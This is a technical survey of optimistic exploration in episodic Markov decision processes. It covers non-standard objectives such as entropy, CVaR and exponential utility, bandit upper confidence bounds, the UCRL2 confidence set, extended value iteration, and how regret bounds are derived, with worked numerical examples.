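# Optimistic exploration in episodic Markov decision processes with objectives other than expected total reward

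## Episodic decision processes and the objectives one can set

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and observing what follows. At the start the agent does not know how the environment responds, so it has to divide its effort between finding out (exploration) and using what it has learned (exploitation). Optimistic exploration is one rule for dividing that effort. The agent keeps a confidence set, meaning all the models of the environment that remain plausible given its data, and acts as if the most favourable of them were true. The agent does well if that model is right; otherwise, its actions tend to lead it to where the model errs, and the data from there shrink the set.

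Researchers developed optimism for maximising expected total reward, but people often have other objectives. An investor may care mainly about bad outcomes, and a robot's designer may want the robot to visit every part of a building about equally often. To determine whether optimism can serve such objectives, we first need to know how to find the best behaviour when the environment is fully known.

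### The process, the policy and the regret

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At step h, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward rₕ(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). The Markov assumption is that, given the current state, action and step, what happens next does not depend on the earlier history. After H steps the episode ends and the agent returns to a start state. The agent plays K episodes. It does not know P, but we assume for simplicity that it knows the rewards, which are easier to learn.

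A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on the current state and step. It is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1, and history-dependent if it may also use earlier states and actions. The return is the total reward of one episode, which is random because every step involves chance. The usual value of a policy π, written V(π), is its expected return.

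The occupancy measure q of a policy lists the probability qₕ(s,a) of being in state s and taking action a at each step h. It has HSA entries. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) write the expected return as the sum of qₕ(s,a)·rₕ(s,a) over all entries, which is linear in q. Dividing qₕ(s,a) by the total probability of being in s at step h recovers the policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the geometry for the discounted setting, where rewards shrink by a discount factor instead of stopping at step H. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. The same is true for episodes. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at some corner, so an agent maximizing expected reward never needs to choose actions at random.

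Regret measures what the agent loses while it learns. With V⋆ for the value of the best policy and πₖ for the policy played in episode k,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V⋆ − V(πₖ)].

A mistake that the agent never corrects makes regret, the total loss over K episodes, grow in proportion to K. If an algorithm keeps regret to order √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy drawn at random from those played is then close to optimal. Regret for another objective F is defined in the same way, with F in place of V.

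### Backward induction and the two facts behind it

When P is known, backward induction finds the best policy for expected total reward. Set V at step H+1 to zero for every state. Then, for h = H, H−1, …, 1, compute

Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′), with the sum over next states s′,

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s,a) over actions a,

and let the policy take an action that attains the maximum. This is the Bellman recursion. It needs about S²AH multiplications, although the number of deterministic policies is A to the power SH.

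A small example is enough for everything that follows. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions, "sure" and "gamble". "Sure" leads to state M, where the reward is 0.5. "Gamble" leads to state G, where the reward is 1, with probability 0.6, and to state B, where the reward is 0, with probability 0.4. Working backwards, the values of M, G and B are 0.5, 1 and 0. At the start, "sure" therefore has value 0.5 and "gamble" has value 0.6·1 + 0.4·0 = 0.6, so the agent should gamble.

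The recursion relies on the linearity of expectation and the Markov property. Because expectation is linear, the agent can summarize everything that might happen after s′ in a single number, average those numbers with the weights P, and add the reward just received. Rewards from earlier steps add the same constant to every option, so they don't affect the choice. The Markov property means that the future depends only on the current state, so the number for s′ is the same however the agent got there. With a different objective, one or both of these properties may no longer help.

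In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective by asking which rankings of policies each can express. Their setting is discounted and their policies do not depend on the time step, but their list suggests a useful way to sort objectives, by whether they are functions of the occupancy measure, the distribution of the return, or the whole trajectory of states and actions. They also conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

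### Functions of the occupancy measure

Expected reward is a linear function of q, and the natural next step is to allow a concave function. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives two standard cases besides expected reward. For imitation, the agent minimises the squared distance between its occupancy measure and an expert's, summed over steps. For exploration, it maximises the entropy of its visits, −Σ q·log q (with a small constant added to q to keep the slope finite), which is largest when the visits are spread evenly.

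In the two-route example, a policy must randomise to maximise the entropy of the final state. If the agent gambles with probability p, it ends in M with probability 1−p, in G with probability 0.6p and in B with probability 0.4p. Always choosing "sure" gives entropy 0, and always choosing "gamble" gives about 0.673 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The maximum is about 1.085 nats, at p ≈ 0.66, just under the 1.099 nats that three equally likely states would give.

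Entropy is not linear in the occupancy measure. The entropy of an average of two occupancy measures exceeds the average of their entropies, so the maximum can lie inside the polytope instead of at a corner. No choice of reward makes 0.66 the only optimal value of p. If ending in M, G and B earned fixed rewards, either one route would have a higher expected reward and the agent would always take it, or the two would tie and every p would be equally good. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves more generally that, for some MDPs and concave objectives, no fixed reward on state-action pairs has the same set of optimal occupancy measures.

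Because of the Markov property, however, memory still cannot improve an objective that depends only on q. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) restates the textbook result that a policy without memory can produce any state distributions that a history-dependent policy can. The division used earlier gives such a policy, which at each step and state plays each action as often as the history-dependent policy plays it there on average.

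An objective can also include constraints. Suppose the agent maximises expected reward but may end in B with probability at most 0.2. Always gambling breaks the limit, and always taking the sure route gives an expected reward of 0.5. Gambling half the time meets the limit exactly and gives 0.55. Both the reward and the constraint are linear in q, but the constraint cuts the polytope and creates new corners, which correspond to randomised policies. Efroni and colleagues note that the Bellman recursion may then fail, and that linear programming over occupancy measures takes its place.

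The Bellman recursion still holds for one member of this family, in which the objective subtracts a penalty from each step's reward. The penalty, such as the divergence from a reference policy, depends only on the action probabilities in the current state. The agent can therefore still maximise state by state, but over action probabilities rather than actions.

Nonlinearity also changes what regret measures. If an agent plays "gamble" in 66% of episodes and "sure" in the rest, the pooled record of final states has nearly maximal entropy. But regret is computed separately for each episode's policy, and the average entropy per episode is only 0.66·0.673 ≈ 0.44. The agent's regret therefore keeps growing by about 0.64 per episode.

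### Functions of the distribution of the return

Risk measures depend on the distribution of the return, not only its mean. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 25% is the average return in the worst quarter of cases. For "gamble", state B alone has probability 0.4, so the return is 0 throughout the worst quarter and the CVaR is 0. For "sure", the CVaR is 0.5. The agent should therefore always take the sure route, since gambling with any positive probability lowers the CVaR.

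The exponential utility of a return Z is (1/λ)·log E[exp(λZ)]. Negative λ makes the agent averse to risk, positive λ makes it seek risk, and as λ goes to 0 the utility tends to E[Z]. With λ = −2, "gamble" has utility −½·log(0.6·e⁻² + 0.4) ≈ 0.37, compared with 0.5 for "sure".

Both measures choose the sure route here but behave very differently once the agent has a history of earlier rewards. Suppose the agent first receives a bonus of 1 with probability 0.8, or nothing, and then faces the same two routes from the same start state. For CVaR at 25% of the total, the best plan is to gamble without the bonus and play safe with it, which scores 0.78. Always playing safe scores 0.70, always gambling scores 0.68, and choosing randomly between the routes without regard to the bonus scores no more than 0.70. An agent without the bonus is in the worst quarter of cases whatever it does, and only the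 average matters within that quarter, so the gamble's average of 0.6 is better than the sure 0.5. An agent with the bonus can still stay out of the worst quarter, and a failed gamble could put it back there.

Because CVaR is not linear, the current state no longer contains everything the agent needs to choose an action, even though the environment is still Markov. The usual remedy is to augment the state with the reward so far. A deterministic rule based on this augmented state is enough.

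Exponential utility is not linear in this sense either, but it does not cause the same problem. Since exp(λ(bonus + rest)) = exp(λ·bonus)·exp(λ·rest), an earlier reward multiplies every option by the same factor and does not affect which option is best. The values still satisfy a recursion, with an exponential average in place of the ordinary one, and the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

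Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that any measure of the return that backward induction can optimise in every MDP must have two properties. Independence means that mixing two return distributions with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them. Translation means that adding the same constant to both returns does not reverse it. CVaR has the translation property but not independence, as the bonus example illustrates. Their main theorem is that, among measures that vary continuously with the distribution, backward induction can optimise only the expectation and the exponential utilities in every MDP, apart from relabellings that rank policies identically. This result is for undiscounted episodes, since exponential utility loses the translation property with discounting.

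### Functions of the whole trajectory

The broadest of these objectives is to maximise the expected value of a score given to each complete episode. For example, a judge might watch a robot's whole run and give it one mark. This objective is still linear. If the agent tosses a coin before the episode to decide between two policies, its expected score is the average of theirs, so randomising never helps. However, the Markov property is no longer useful, because the score of what comes next depends on what came before.

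Mutti, De Santi and Restelli illustrate this with a robot that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to cover both. If its policy depends only on the current state, the robot has to choose at random each time it is in the middle, and it sometimes covers the same room twice. With a policy that depends on the history, it goes to the room it hasn't covered. A policy that depends on the state and the step, as policies here may, could solve this case by sending the robot left first and then right. But if chance decides which room comes first, a fixed order doesn't work, and the robot has to remember which room it has covered.

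In principle, one can always restore the recursion by making the entire history the state. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) do this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* and give the score as a reward at the last step. Backward induction then works and returns a deterministic policy, but the number of histories grows exponentially with H. The difficulty lies in the problem as well as the encoding, since the earlier work on the two rooms proves that finding the best history-dependent policy for the entropy of one episode's visits is NP-hard in general.

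It is easy to confuse this kind of objective with a function of the occupancy measure. "Maximise the entropy of visits" can mean the entropy of the average visits over infinitely many episodes, or the average of the entropies of single episodes. In the two-route example, the first reaches 1.085, while the second is 0 under every policy because each episode ends in a single state. The two readings agree for expected reward, with or without linear constraints on expected costs, but they differ for imitation and exploration. The second Mutti paper bounds the loss from optimising the infinite-episode version when the objective depends on the record of n episodes. The loss is at most on the order of LH√(S/n), where L limits how fast the objective can change with the visits. This bound is reassuring for a thousand episodes but nearly uninformative for one.

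### Why published bounds carry different powers of H

Regret bounds for the same problem may contain √H, H, H^1.5 or no H at all, and much of the difference comes from convention. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret for expected reward under the common conventions, up to constants and logarithmic factors and for large K.

| | Total reward at most H | Total reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
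| Same transitions at every step | √(H²SAK) | √(SAK) |
| Transitions vary with the step | √(H³SAK) | √(HSAK) |

Moving from the left-hand column to the right-hand one is a change of units, because dividing every reward by H also divides the regret by H. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) notes in a footnote that when the total reward is at most some number other than 1, the regret scales with that number. Papers in the left-hand column often assume rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the total is at most H, which is weaker because a single step may then give the whole amount.

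Problems lower in the table really are harder. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove the lower bounds in the left-hand column and explain the extra factor with a family of hard cases. The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then makes its way to one of many states and takes an action there, which sends it to a good or a bad state for the rest of the episode. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed step onward, late enough that the agent loses nothing by waiting. One action, taken in one state at one step, slightly improves the odds of reaching the good state. The agent is in effect searching HSA slot machines whose prizes are of order H. Searching n machines over K rounds leads to regret of about √(nK) times the prize, which gives H·√(HSAK), or √(H³SAK). If transitions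 are the same at every step, timing doesn't affect the odds, so there are only SA machines and the bound is smaller by a factor of √H.

Algorithms match these figures. Zhang and colleagues reach √(H³SAK) for every K, apart from logarithms and the trivial ceiling HK. For fixed transitions and total reward at most 1, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reach √(SAK) plus a term S⁸A³ that depends on K only through logarithms. With 10 states and 2 actions, √(SAK) exceeds this extra term only after about 10¹⁶ episodes, so the match holds only for very large K.

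The letter T can also cause confusion, because it stands for the number of episodes in some papers and the number of steps, HK, in others. When T = HK, √(H³SAK) becomes √(H²SAT).

CVaR can also be converted between units, because it shrinks in proportion when all rewards do. This conversion fails for exponential utility if λ is held fixed. If the payments in the two-route example are multiplied by ten and λ stays at −2, the gamble is worth about 0.46, not 3.7. Keeping the same preferences in the new units requires dividing λ by ten as well. Entropy involves no reward, so its scale depends on the number of states and actions and on whether it is summed over the H steps.

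## Choosing a plausible model: from bandit indices to UCRL2 (1985–2010)

Backward induction needs the transition probabilities, and a learning agent has only estimates of them. If it plans as though the estimates were exact, a single episode can mislead it permanently. In the two-route example, the first gamble ends in B with probability 0.4. If it does, the agent estimates the value of gambling as 0. It then takes the sure route in every later episode, losing 0.1 each time, and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

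So the agent has to try actions that look inferior, but not too often. Statisticians worked out how often for a simpler problem without states.

### Upper confidence bounds for slot machines

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among k slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown distribution of payouts. This is a decision process with one state and H = 1. In an early solution for two arms, proposed by Herbert Robbins, the player reserves some rounds for each arm in advance and plays the arm with the higher average so far in all other rounds. If the reserved rounds never stop but become increasingly rare, the average reward approaches that of the better arm. However, the best schedule of reserved rounds depends on the unknown distributions.

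Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, let the data determine when to explore. They first proved how much exploration is unavoidable. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every power of the number of rounds n, whatever the distributions, then in the long run it must play each inferior arm at least about (log n)/I times. Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's distribution and the best arm's, which measures how quickly samples from the arm reveal that it isn't the best. If two arms give reward 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, I is about 0.0204, so the player must try the worse arm about 49·log n times. That is roughly 450 times in 10,000 rounds and another 113 for each further tenfold increase in n.

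Their own rule attains this minimum. For each arm, the player computes an upper confidence bound, a number that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. With normally distributed payouts of standard deviation σ, the bound after i samples is close to the sample mean plus σ√(2·log n/i). The leader is the arm with the highest sample mean among those the player has tried in at least a fixed fraction of rounds. The player considers the arms in rotation and plays the one whose turn it is if its upper bound is at least the leader's sample mean. Otherwise the player plays the leader. An arm's bound rises with log n while it is not being played, so the player never abandons it.

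Later rules were simpler. *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, which Lai published in 1987, gives rules based on upper confidence bounds that are optimal in the long run and also did well in simulations of moderate length. Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret*, constructed indices that need only each arm's sample mean. An index is a score that the player computes for each arm separately, and the player chooses the arm with the highest one. Maillard, in *Regret minimization in Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the index known as UCB (for "upper confidence bound") at round t as

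sample mean of a + √(2σ²·log(t³)/N(a)),

where N(a) counts the plays of arm a. The second term is an exploration bonus. One can also read the formula as a joint choice: among all arms, and all means that lie within each arm's confidence interval, pick the pair with the highest mean. That reading carries over to decision processes.

### From optimistic actions to optimistic models

With several states, the agent may need a long run of deliberate actions to reach the states it needs to explore. Maillard illustrates this with RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states along a river. The agent can earn 0.01 per step by staying at the left bank or 1 per step at the far right, but in the middle of the river, an attempt to swim right succeeds with probability only 0.35. An agent that plans with its estimates and occasionally acts at random rarely swims right for long enough to find the large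 reward, and the best amount of randomness differs from problem to problem.

Treating each policy as an arm with its own index would also be infeasible, because there are far too many policies. A model solves both problems. One observation of a state-action pair improves the agent's predictions for every policy that uses it, and planning in the model produces the sequence of actions that leads to a poorly known pair.

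This is why optimism in decision processes usually means optimism about the model. The agent chooses the model in its confidence set and the policy that together give the highest value. If the set contains the true model, this planned value is at least the true optimum, because the agent could have chosen the true model and its best policy. If the policy's true value is lower than planned, the difference must come from errors in the transitions of state-action pairs that the policy visits, and the agent collects data on exactly those pairs as it follows the policy. An agent that planned with the least favourable model could avoid a good action forever and never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

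Burnetas and Katehakis's *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997) ranks the actions in each state by an index, as bandit algorithms do. The agent computes the index by inflating the right-hand side of the estimated Bellman equation. It is optimistic only about the transition from the current state, and takes the values of later states from the estimates. The regret grows like log T over T steps, the best possible rate. But Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) point out in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that the log T rate leaves out an additive term exponential in the number of states, and that the guarantee covers only processes in which every policy eventually reaches every state.

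R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is optimistic only about states for which the agent has too little data. The agent plans as if these unknown states gave the highest possible reward, and uses its estimates as they are for the known ones. It comes within ε of the optimal average reward after a time that grows like 1/ε³. If we set T to that time, the regret is about εT, or T^(2/3), which Jaksch and colleagues note is the best bound that follows from the guarantee. The agent must also be given, or guess, how long an optimal policy takes for its average reward to settle.

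Strehl and Littman replaced the sharp threshold with a confidence interval that narrows gradually as visits accumulate. Their method, model-based interval estimation, computes an optimistic policy as UCRL2 later would, but for discounted rewards and with a weaker notion of regret. This regret compares the agent with an optimal policy only from the states the agent reaches. Jaksch and colleagues point out that if the discount factor is 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret by this measure, even if it never reaches the states with high rewards.

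In 2006, Auer and Ortner's *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* applied joint optimism to the long-run average reward, with full regret. Its algorithm, UCRL ("upper confidence reinforcement learning"), has a regret bound that grows like log T but contains a factor S⁵ and is divided by the square of the gap between the best policy and the next best. The bound is useless for any realistic T when those two policies are nearly tied. The analysis also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. UCRL's successor, UCRL2, relaxes that assumption, measures errors in the model differently, and has a regret bound that doesn't involve the gap.

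### The UCRL2 confidence set

UCRL2 estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies. Its estimate P̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of the agent's N(s,a) tries of action a in state s that led to s′. A distribution P̃ over next states is plausible for the pair (s,a) if its L1 distance from P̂, the sum over s′ of |P̃(s′) − P̂(s′|s,a)|, is at most a radius called the pair's confidence width. The L1 distance between two distributions ranges from 0 to 2, and shifting probability m in P̂ from one next state to another gives a distribution at distance 2m.

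To choose the radius, we need to know how far observed frequencies tend to stray from the truth. Weissman and colleagues answered this in 2003. After n independent samples from a distribution over S outcomes, the probability that the L1 distance between frequencies and truth is ε or more is at most

(2^S − 2)·exp(−nε²/2).

Maillard sketches the reason. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the frequencies overstate the probability of any set of outcomes. There are 2^S − 2 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. Each sample is either in a given set or not, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the set's frequency overshoots by at least ε/2 by exp(−nε²/2). Summing these probabilities over all the sets gives the bound. Solving for ε puts 2^S inside a logarithm under a square root, so the radius scales as √(S/n). Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration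 Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, note that the L1 error itself scales with √S, so a better proof would not remove this factor.

The inequality covers one pair and one fixed number of samples. UCRL2 needs a guarantee for all SA pairs, at every time t, and for every possible value of N(s,a), because the number of visits is itself random and depends on what the agent has seen. The standard tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Jaksch and colleagues allow each combination of pair, visit count and time a failure probability of δ/(20t⁷SA). Summed over pairs and over counts up to t − 1, this stays below δ/(20t⁶), which shrinks so fast that the total over all times is only a small fraction of δ. Solving for the radius and rounding up gives

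√(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N(s,a)),

with 1 in place of N(s,a) for pairs that the agent has never tried. The 14 is twice the 7 in t⁷. The radius shrinks as the agent visits the pair and grows very slowly while it does not, much like Lai and Robbins's bound for an idle arm.

### The same set in numbers

Suppose the agent has gambled 100 times in the two-route example and reached G 60 times. If it knows that only G and B are possible, Weissman's bound with S = 2 is 2·exp(−50ε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% radius of about 0.27. Raising the probability of G lowers that of B by the same amount, and both changes count toward the radius, so the optimist can add half the radius to 0.6 and plan with a success probability of about 0.74. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates a sharper version of the inequality,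 which helps when the true distribution is lopsided. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would only reduce the radius from 0.272 to 0.270.

The result is very different with UCRL2's own constants. The example has four states and two actions, and 100 episodes of two steps make t = 200. With δ = 0.05, the radius is √(56·log(16,000)/100), or about 2.33. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so the set contains every distribution. Even after 100 gambles, it still includes models in which gambling always succeeds, always fails, or leads back to the start.

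Some of this is due to the final rounding. Without it, the radius would be 0.98, which rules out a gamble that always fails. The optimist would still plan as if success were certain, because 0.6 plus half of 0.98 exceeds 1. If the success rate stays at 60%, the planned probability under the published formula drops below 1 only after about 1,050 gambles. It takes nearly 11,000 to reach the 0.74 that the simpler bound gave after 100.

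These constants matter a great deal in practice, although they don't affect how regret grows with T, which is what the theory is about. As long as the sets exclude almost nothing, the agent's data hardly influence its plan, and it spends its time trying everything. Maillard says that the basic algorithm does not do well in experiments despite its guarantees, and blames loose confidence bounds. Anyone who runs such an algorithm will probably have to shrink the radius by hand, after which the proof no longer applies, or use tighter sets, such as Bernstein intervals for the separate entries. Auer and Ortner had already recommended using the variance of the estimates in practice.

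### Extended value iteration

The confidence set contains infinitely many models, so the agent cannot plan in each one and compare. Jaksch and colleagues make the choice of model part of the action. In state s, the planner picks an action a and also a plausible distribution for the next state. This turns the whole set into one ordinary MDP with a larger menu of actions, and a form of the Bellman recursion solves it:

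uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + max over plausible P̃ of Σ P̃(s′)·uᵢ(s′) }.

Here uᵢ(s) is the highest expected total reward achievable in i steps from s under any model in the set, with u₀ = 0. (UCRL2 also estimates the rewards, and uses the upper end of their confidence intervals in place of r.) This method works because the set constrains each state-action pair separately, so choosing a favourable distribution for one pair does not restrict the choices for another.

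The inner maximum looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but the sum is linear in P̃, so the best choice is a corner of the plausible region. Strehl and Littman had found a quick way to compute it:

1. Sort the next states by their value uᵢ.
2. Start from the observed frequencies and add half the radius to the probability of the best next state, stopping at 1.
3. Remove the excess from the worst state, then from the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

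Removing probability from the other states uses the other half of the radius. Suppose that an action has led to G, M and B in 50%, 30% and 20% of trials, that their values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the radius is 0.5. The planner raises G's probability to 0.75. It then removes 0.25 from the other states, taking all 0.2 from B and the remaining 0.05 from M. The action's value rises from 0.65 to 0.875.

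This requires only one ranking of next states, from best to worst. After that sort, it takes about S operations per state-action pair, so a full pass over states and actions takes about S²A. A Bellman pass with known transitions takes the same order of operations, so optimism adds little computation when the objective is expected reward.

Now suppose the agent is unsure of both routes and thinks "sure" could lead to M or G. After 100 gambles with 60 successes, gambling has an optimistic value of 0.74 under the 95% bound. If the agent has never tried "sure", that route could lead to G every time, so its optimistic value is 1 and the agent takes it. Each arrival in M lowers this value. After nine arrivals it is 0.73, and the agent goes back to gambling. Nine trials were enough because they all led to the same mediocre outcome, so the optimistic value fell below 0.74 even though the confidence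 interval was still wide.

Optimism loses more reward when the uncertain action is the worse one. If gambles succeeded only 40% of the time, the agent would keep gambling until half the radius fell below 0.1, which would take 185 trials and lose about 18 units of reward. If the gap were half as large, the agent would need four times as many trials and lose half as much reward on each.

### Planning again when a count doubles

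In UCRL2's setting, the agent acts continuously, with no set times for computing a new policy. The algorithm divides time into stretches of varying length and keeps one policy throughout each. Jaksch and colleagues call these stretches "episodes", but "epochs" avoids confusion with episodes of fixed length H. An epoch ends when the agent tries a state-action pair for the first time, or when the number of times it has used some pair has doubled since the epoch began.

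There are two reasons to wait until a count doubles before replanning. The first, which Auer and Ortner gave for a similar rule in UCRL, is that estimates change little over a few steps, while switching policies can lose reward. A policy may achieve its high average reward only after the agent has reached a favourable region, and an agent that switches too often could spend all its time moving between regions. The second reason is computational. Each count can double only a limited number of times, so there are at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) epochs in T steps. With 10 states and 2 actions, a million steps need at most 372 rounds of planning.

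Waiting longer to replan would save more computation, but the policy would be based on outdated data. Under the doubling rule, no count during an epoch can exceed twice its value at the start (apart from first visits). The confidence width the agent planned with is therefore never much more than √2 times the width its latest data would justify, so the regret bound grows only by a constant factor.

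When the process restarts every H steps, the travelling problem disappears because each policy begins from the start state. The agent can compute a new plan before every episode, and the doubling rule only reduces computation.

### The diameter, and what restarts change

In the UCRL2 setting, the agent takes T steps without restarts. The transition probabilities are the same at every step, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The benchmark is ρ⋆, the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve, and the regret is Tρ⋆ minus the total reward collected.

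Under these rules, a mistake can have lasting effects. An agent that wanders into a poor region must find its way out, and how long this takes depends on the environment. Jaksch and colleagues measure it with the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average; D is the largest of these averages. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

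34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

for every starting state and every T > 1. The agent doesn't need to know D. They also prove a second bound, which grows only like log T but depends on the gap between the best and second-best average reward, as UCRL's did.

The factor D comes from the range of the planner's values. If the agent plans with a distribution that is wrong by some L1 distance, the error in value is at most that distance times the range of values of the next states. This range is at most D because the true model is in the set, so the planner can travel from a worse state to a better one in at most D steps on average, forfeiting at most D units of reward. The factor S is the product of two √S factors, one from the L1 radius and one from adding up the widths over SA pairs.

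No algorithm can do much better in its dependence on T. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), provided S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. A shorter 2008 conference version by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, with the same title, has the simplest explanation of the construction. It starts with two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and the agent moves between them with a probability p of order 1/D per step. In the state with reward 0, one action raises the chance of leaving slightly, to p + ε. The construction then connects about S/2 copies of this pair, only one of which contains the special action. The agent has to test on the order of SA actions, each about p/ε² times, before it can recognise the right one. If ε is about √(pSA/T), this takes a constant fraction of all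 T steps, and the regret is of order √(DSAT).

The two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), apart from logarithms and constants. In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right powers of D and S. The upper bound also has a large constant. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, it falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 530 million steps.

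The diameter can also exaggerate the difficulty because it ignores rewards. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, count only the reward that the agent loses while moving between states, compared with receiving the maximum reward at every step. In one of their two-state examples, moving from one state to the other takes 20 steps on average but loses at most 0.11 in reward per step, so the diameter is 20 but the maximum expected hitting cost is 2.2. They show that this smaller quantity can replace D in the bound without changing the algorithm.

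If the agent cannot reach some state at all, D is infinite and optimism can fail completely. Jaksch and colleagues explain that UCRL2's plausible models always include one in which an unreachable state pays the maximum reward and the agent has a tiny chance of reaching it. With unlimited time, the agent in that model eventually arrives and then collects the maximum forever, so policies that rely on the imaginary transition look as good as any. More data make the assumed chance smaller but never zero. Auer and Ortner had noticed the same problem in UCRL, where the agent cannot rule out a transition that never happens.

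Restarting every H steps removes this problem and the need for a diameter. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the value of the rest of an episode is between 0 and H in every model. The range of next-state values is therefore at most H, and the proof needs no argument about travel between states. An agent that enters a bad region leaves it when the episode ends, even if no policy could have led it out. An imaginary transition can raise the planned value of an action by at most its assumed probability times H, and this amount shrinks as the agent gathers data.

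Planning is also simpler, because extended value iteration becomes backward induction with the same inner step and stops after exactly H passes, whereas UCRL2 has to iterate until the values rise by nearly the same amount in every state. Replacing D with H in the UCRL2 calculation gives regret of order HS√(AT), up to logarithms, when the transitions are the same at every step. Since T = HK, this equals √(H³S²AK), which is √(HS) times the lowest achievable worst-case regret when the total reward per episode is at most H.

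## The regret argument for episodes and how it was sharpened (2010–2026)

The bound √(H³S²AK) comes from a four-step argument. Most later work on optimism, for both expected reward and other objectives, replaces one or two of these steps and keeps the rest.

Assume for now that the transitions are the same at every step and that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so that an episode's total is at most H. Before episode k, the agent finds the policy πₖ and the plausible model that together have the highest value, called the planned value Ṽₖ.

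### From confidence widths to regret

The argument begins with a confidence set that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the true model P in every episode. To ensure this, the agent chooses a confidence width w(s,a) of order √(S·log(SAT/δ)/N(s,a)).

Whenever it does, Ṽₖ is at least V⋆, because the planner could have chosen P and its best policy. The loss V⋆ − V(πₖ) is then at most Ṽₖ − V(πₖ). Optimism helps because it replaces V⋆, the value of a policy that the agent may never have tried, with Ṽₖ, so that both terms of the difference concern the policy the agent is about to play.

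The third step compares the values of one policy in two models. Let Ṽₕ(s) and Vₕ(s) be the values of πₖ from step h onward in the chosen model P̃ and in the true one. Both satisfy the Bellman equation with the same reward, so in a state s where the policy plays a,

Ṽₕ(s) − Vₕ(s) = Σ [P̃(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)]·Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ P(s′|s,a)·[Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ₊₁(s′)].

The last sum is the same difference one step later, averaged over the true next states. Substituting the formula into itself until the episode ends gives the value-difference lemma:

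planned value − true value = E[ Σₕ Σ (P̃ − P)(s′|sₕ,aₕ)·Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where the inner sum is over s′ and the expectation is over episodes in the true environment. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, call each term a surplus. It is the amount by which an action's planned value exceeds its reward plus the true average of the planned next values. In this form, the lemma also covers algorithms that compute optimistic values without choosing a model.

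The entries of P̃ − P sum to zero, so subtracting H/2 from every next value leaves the surplus unchanged. The shifted values lie between −H/2 and H/2, so each surplus is at most H/2 times the L1 distance between P̃ and P. Both models are within w(s,a) of the observed frequencies, so the distance is at most 2w(s,a) and the surplus is at most H·w(s,a). The factor of one half is exact in the two-route example. If the agent plans with a success probability of 0.74 and the true probability is 0.6, the L1 distance is 0.28. The next values span a range of 1, so the overestimate is 0.14, half the L1 distance.

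It remains to add up the widths. The nth visit to a pair contributes about 1/√n, and

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The visit counts of all pairs sum to T = HK, so the total is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and it never exceeds 2√(SAT). With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps, this bound is about 8,900, compared with 2,000 if all visits went to a single pair.

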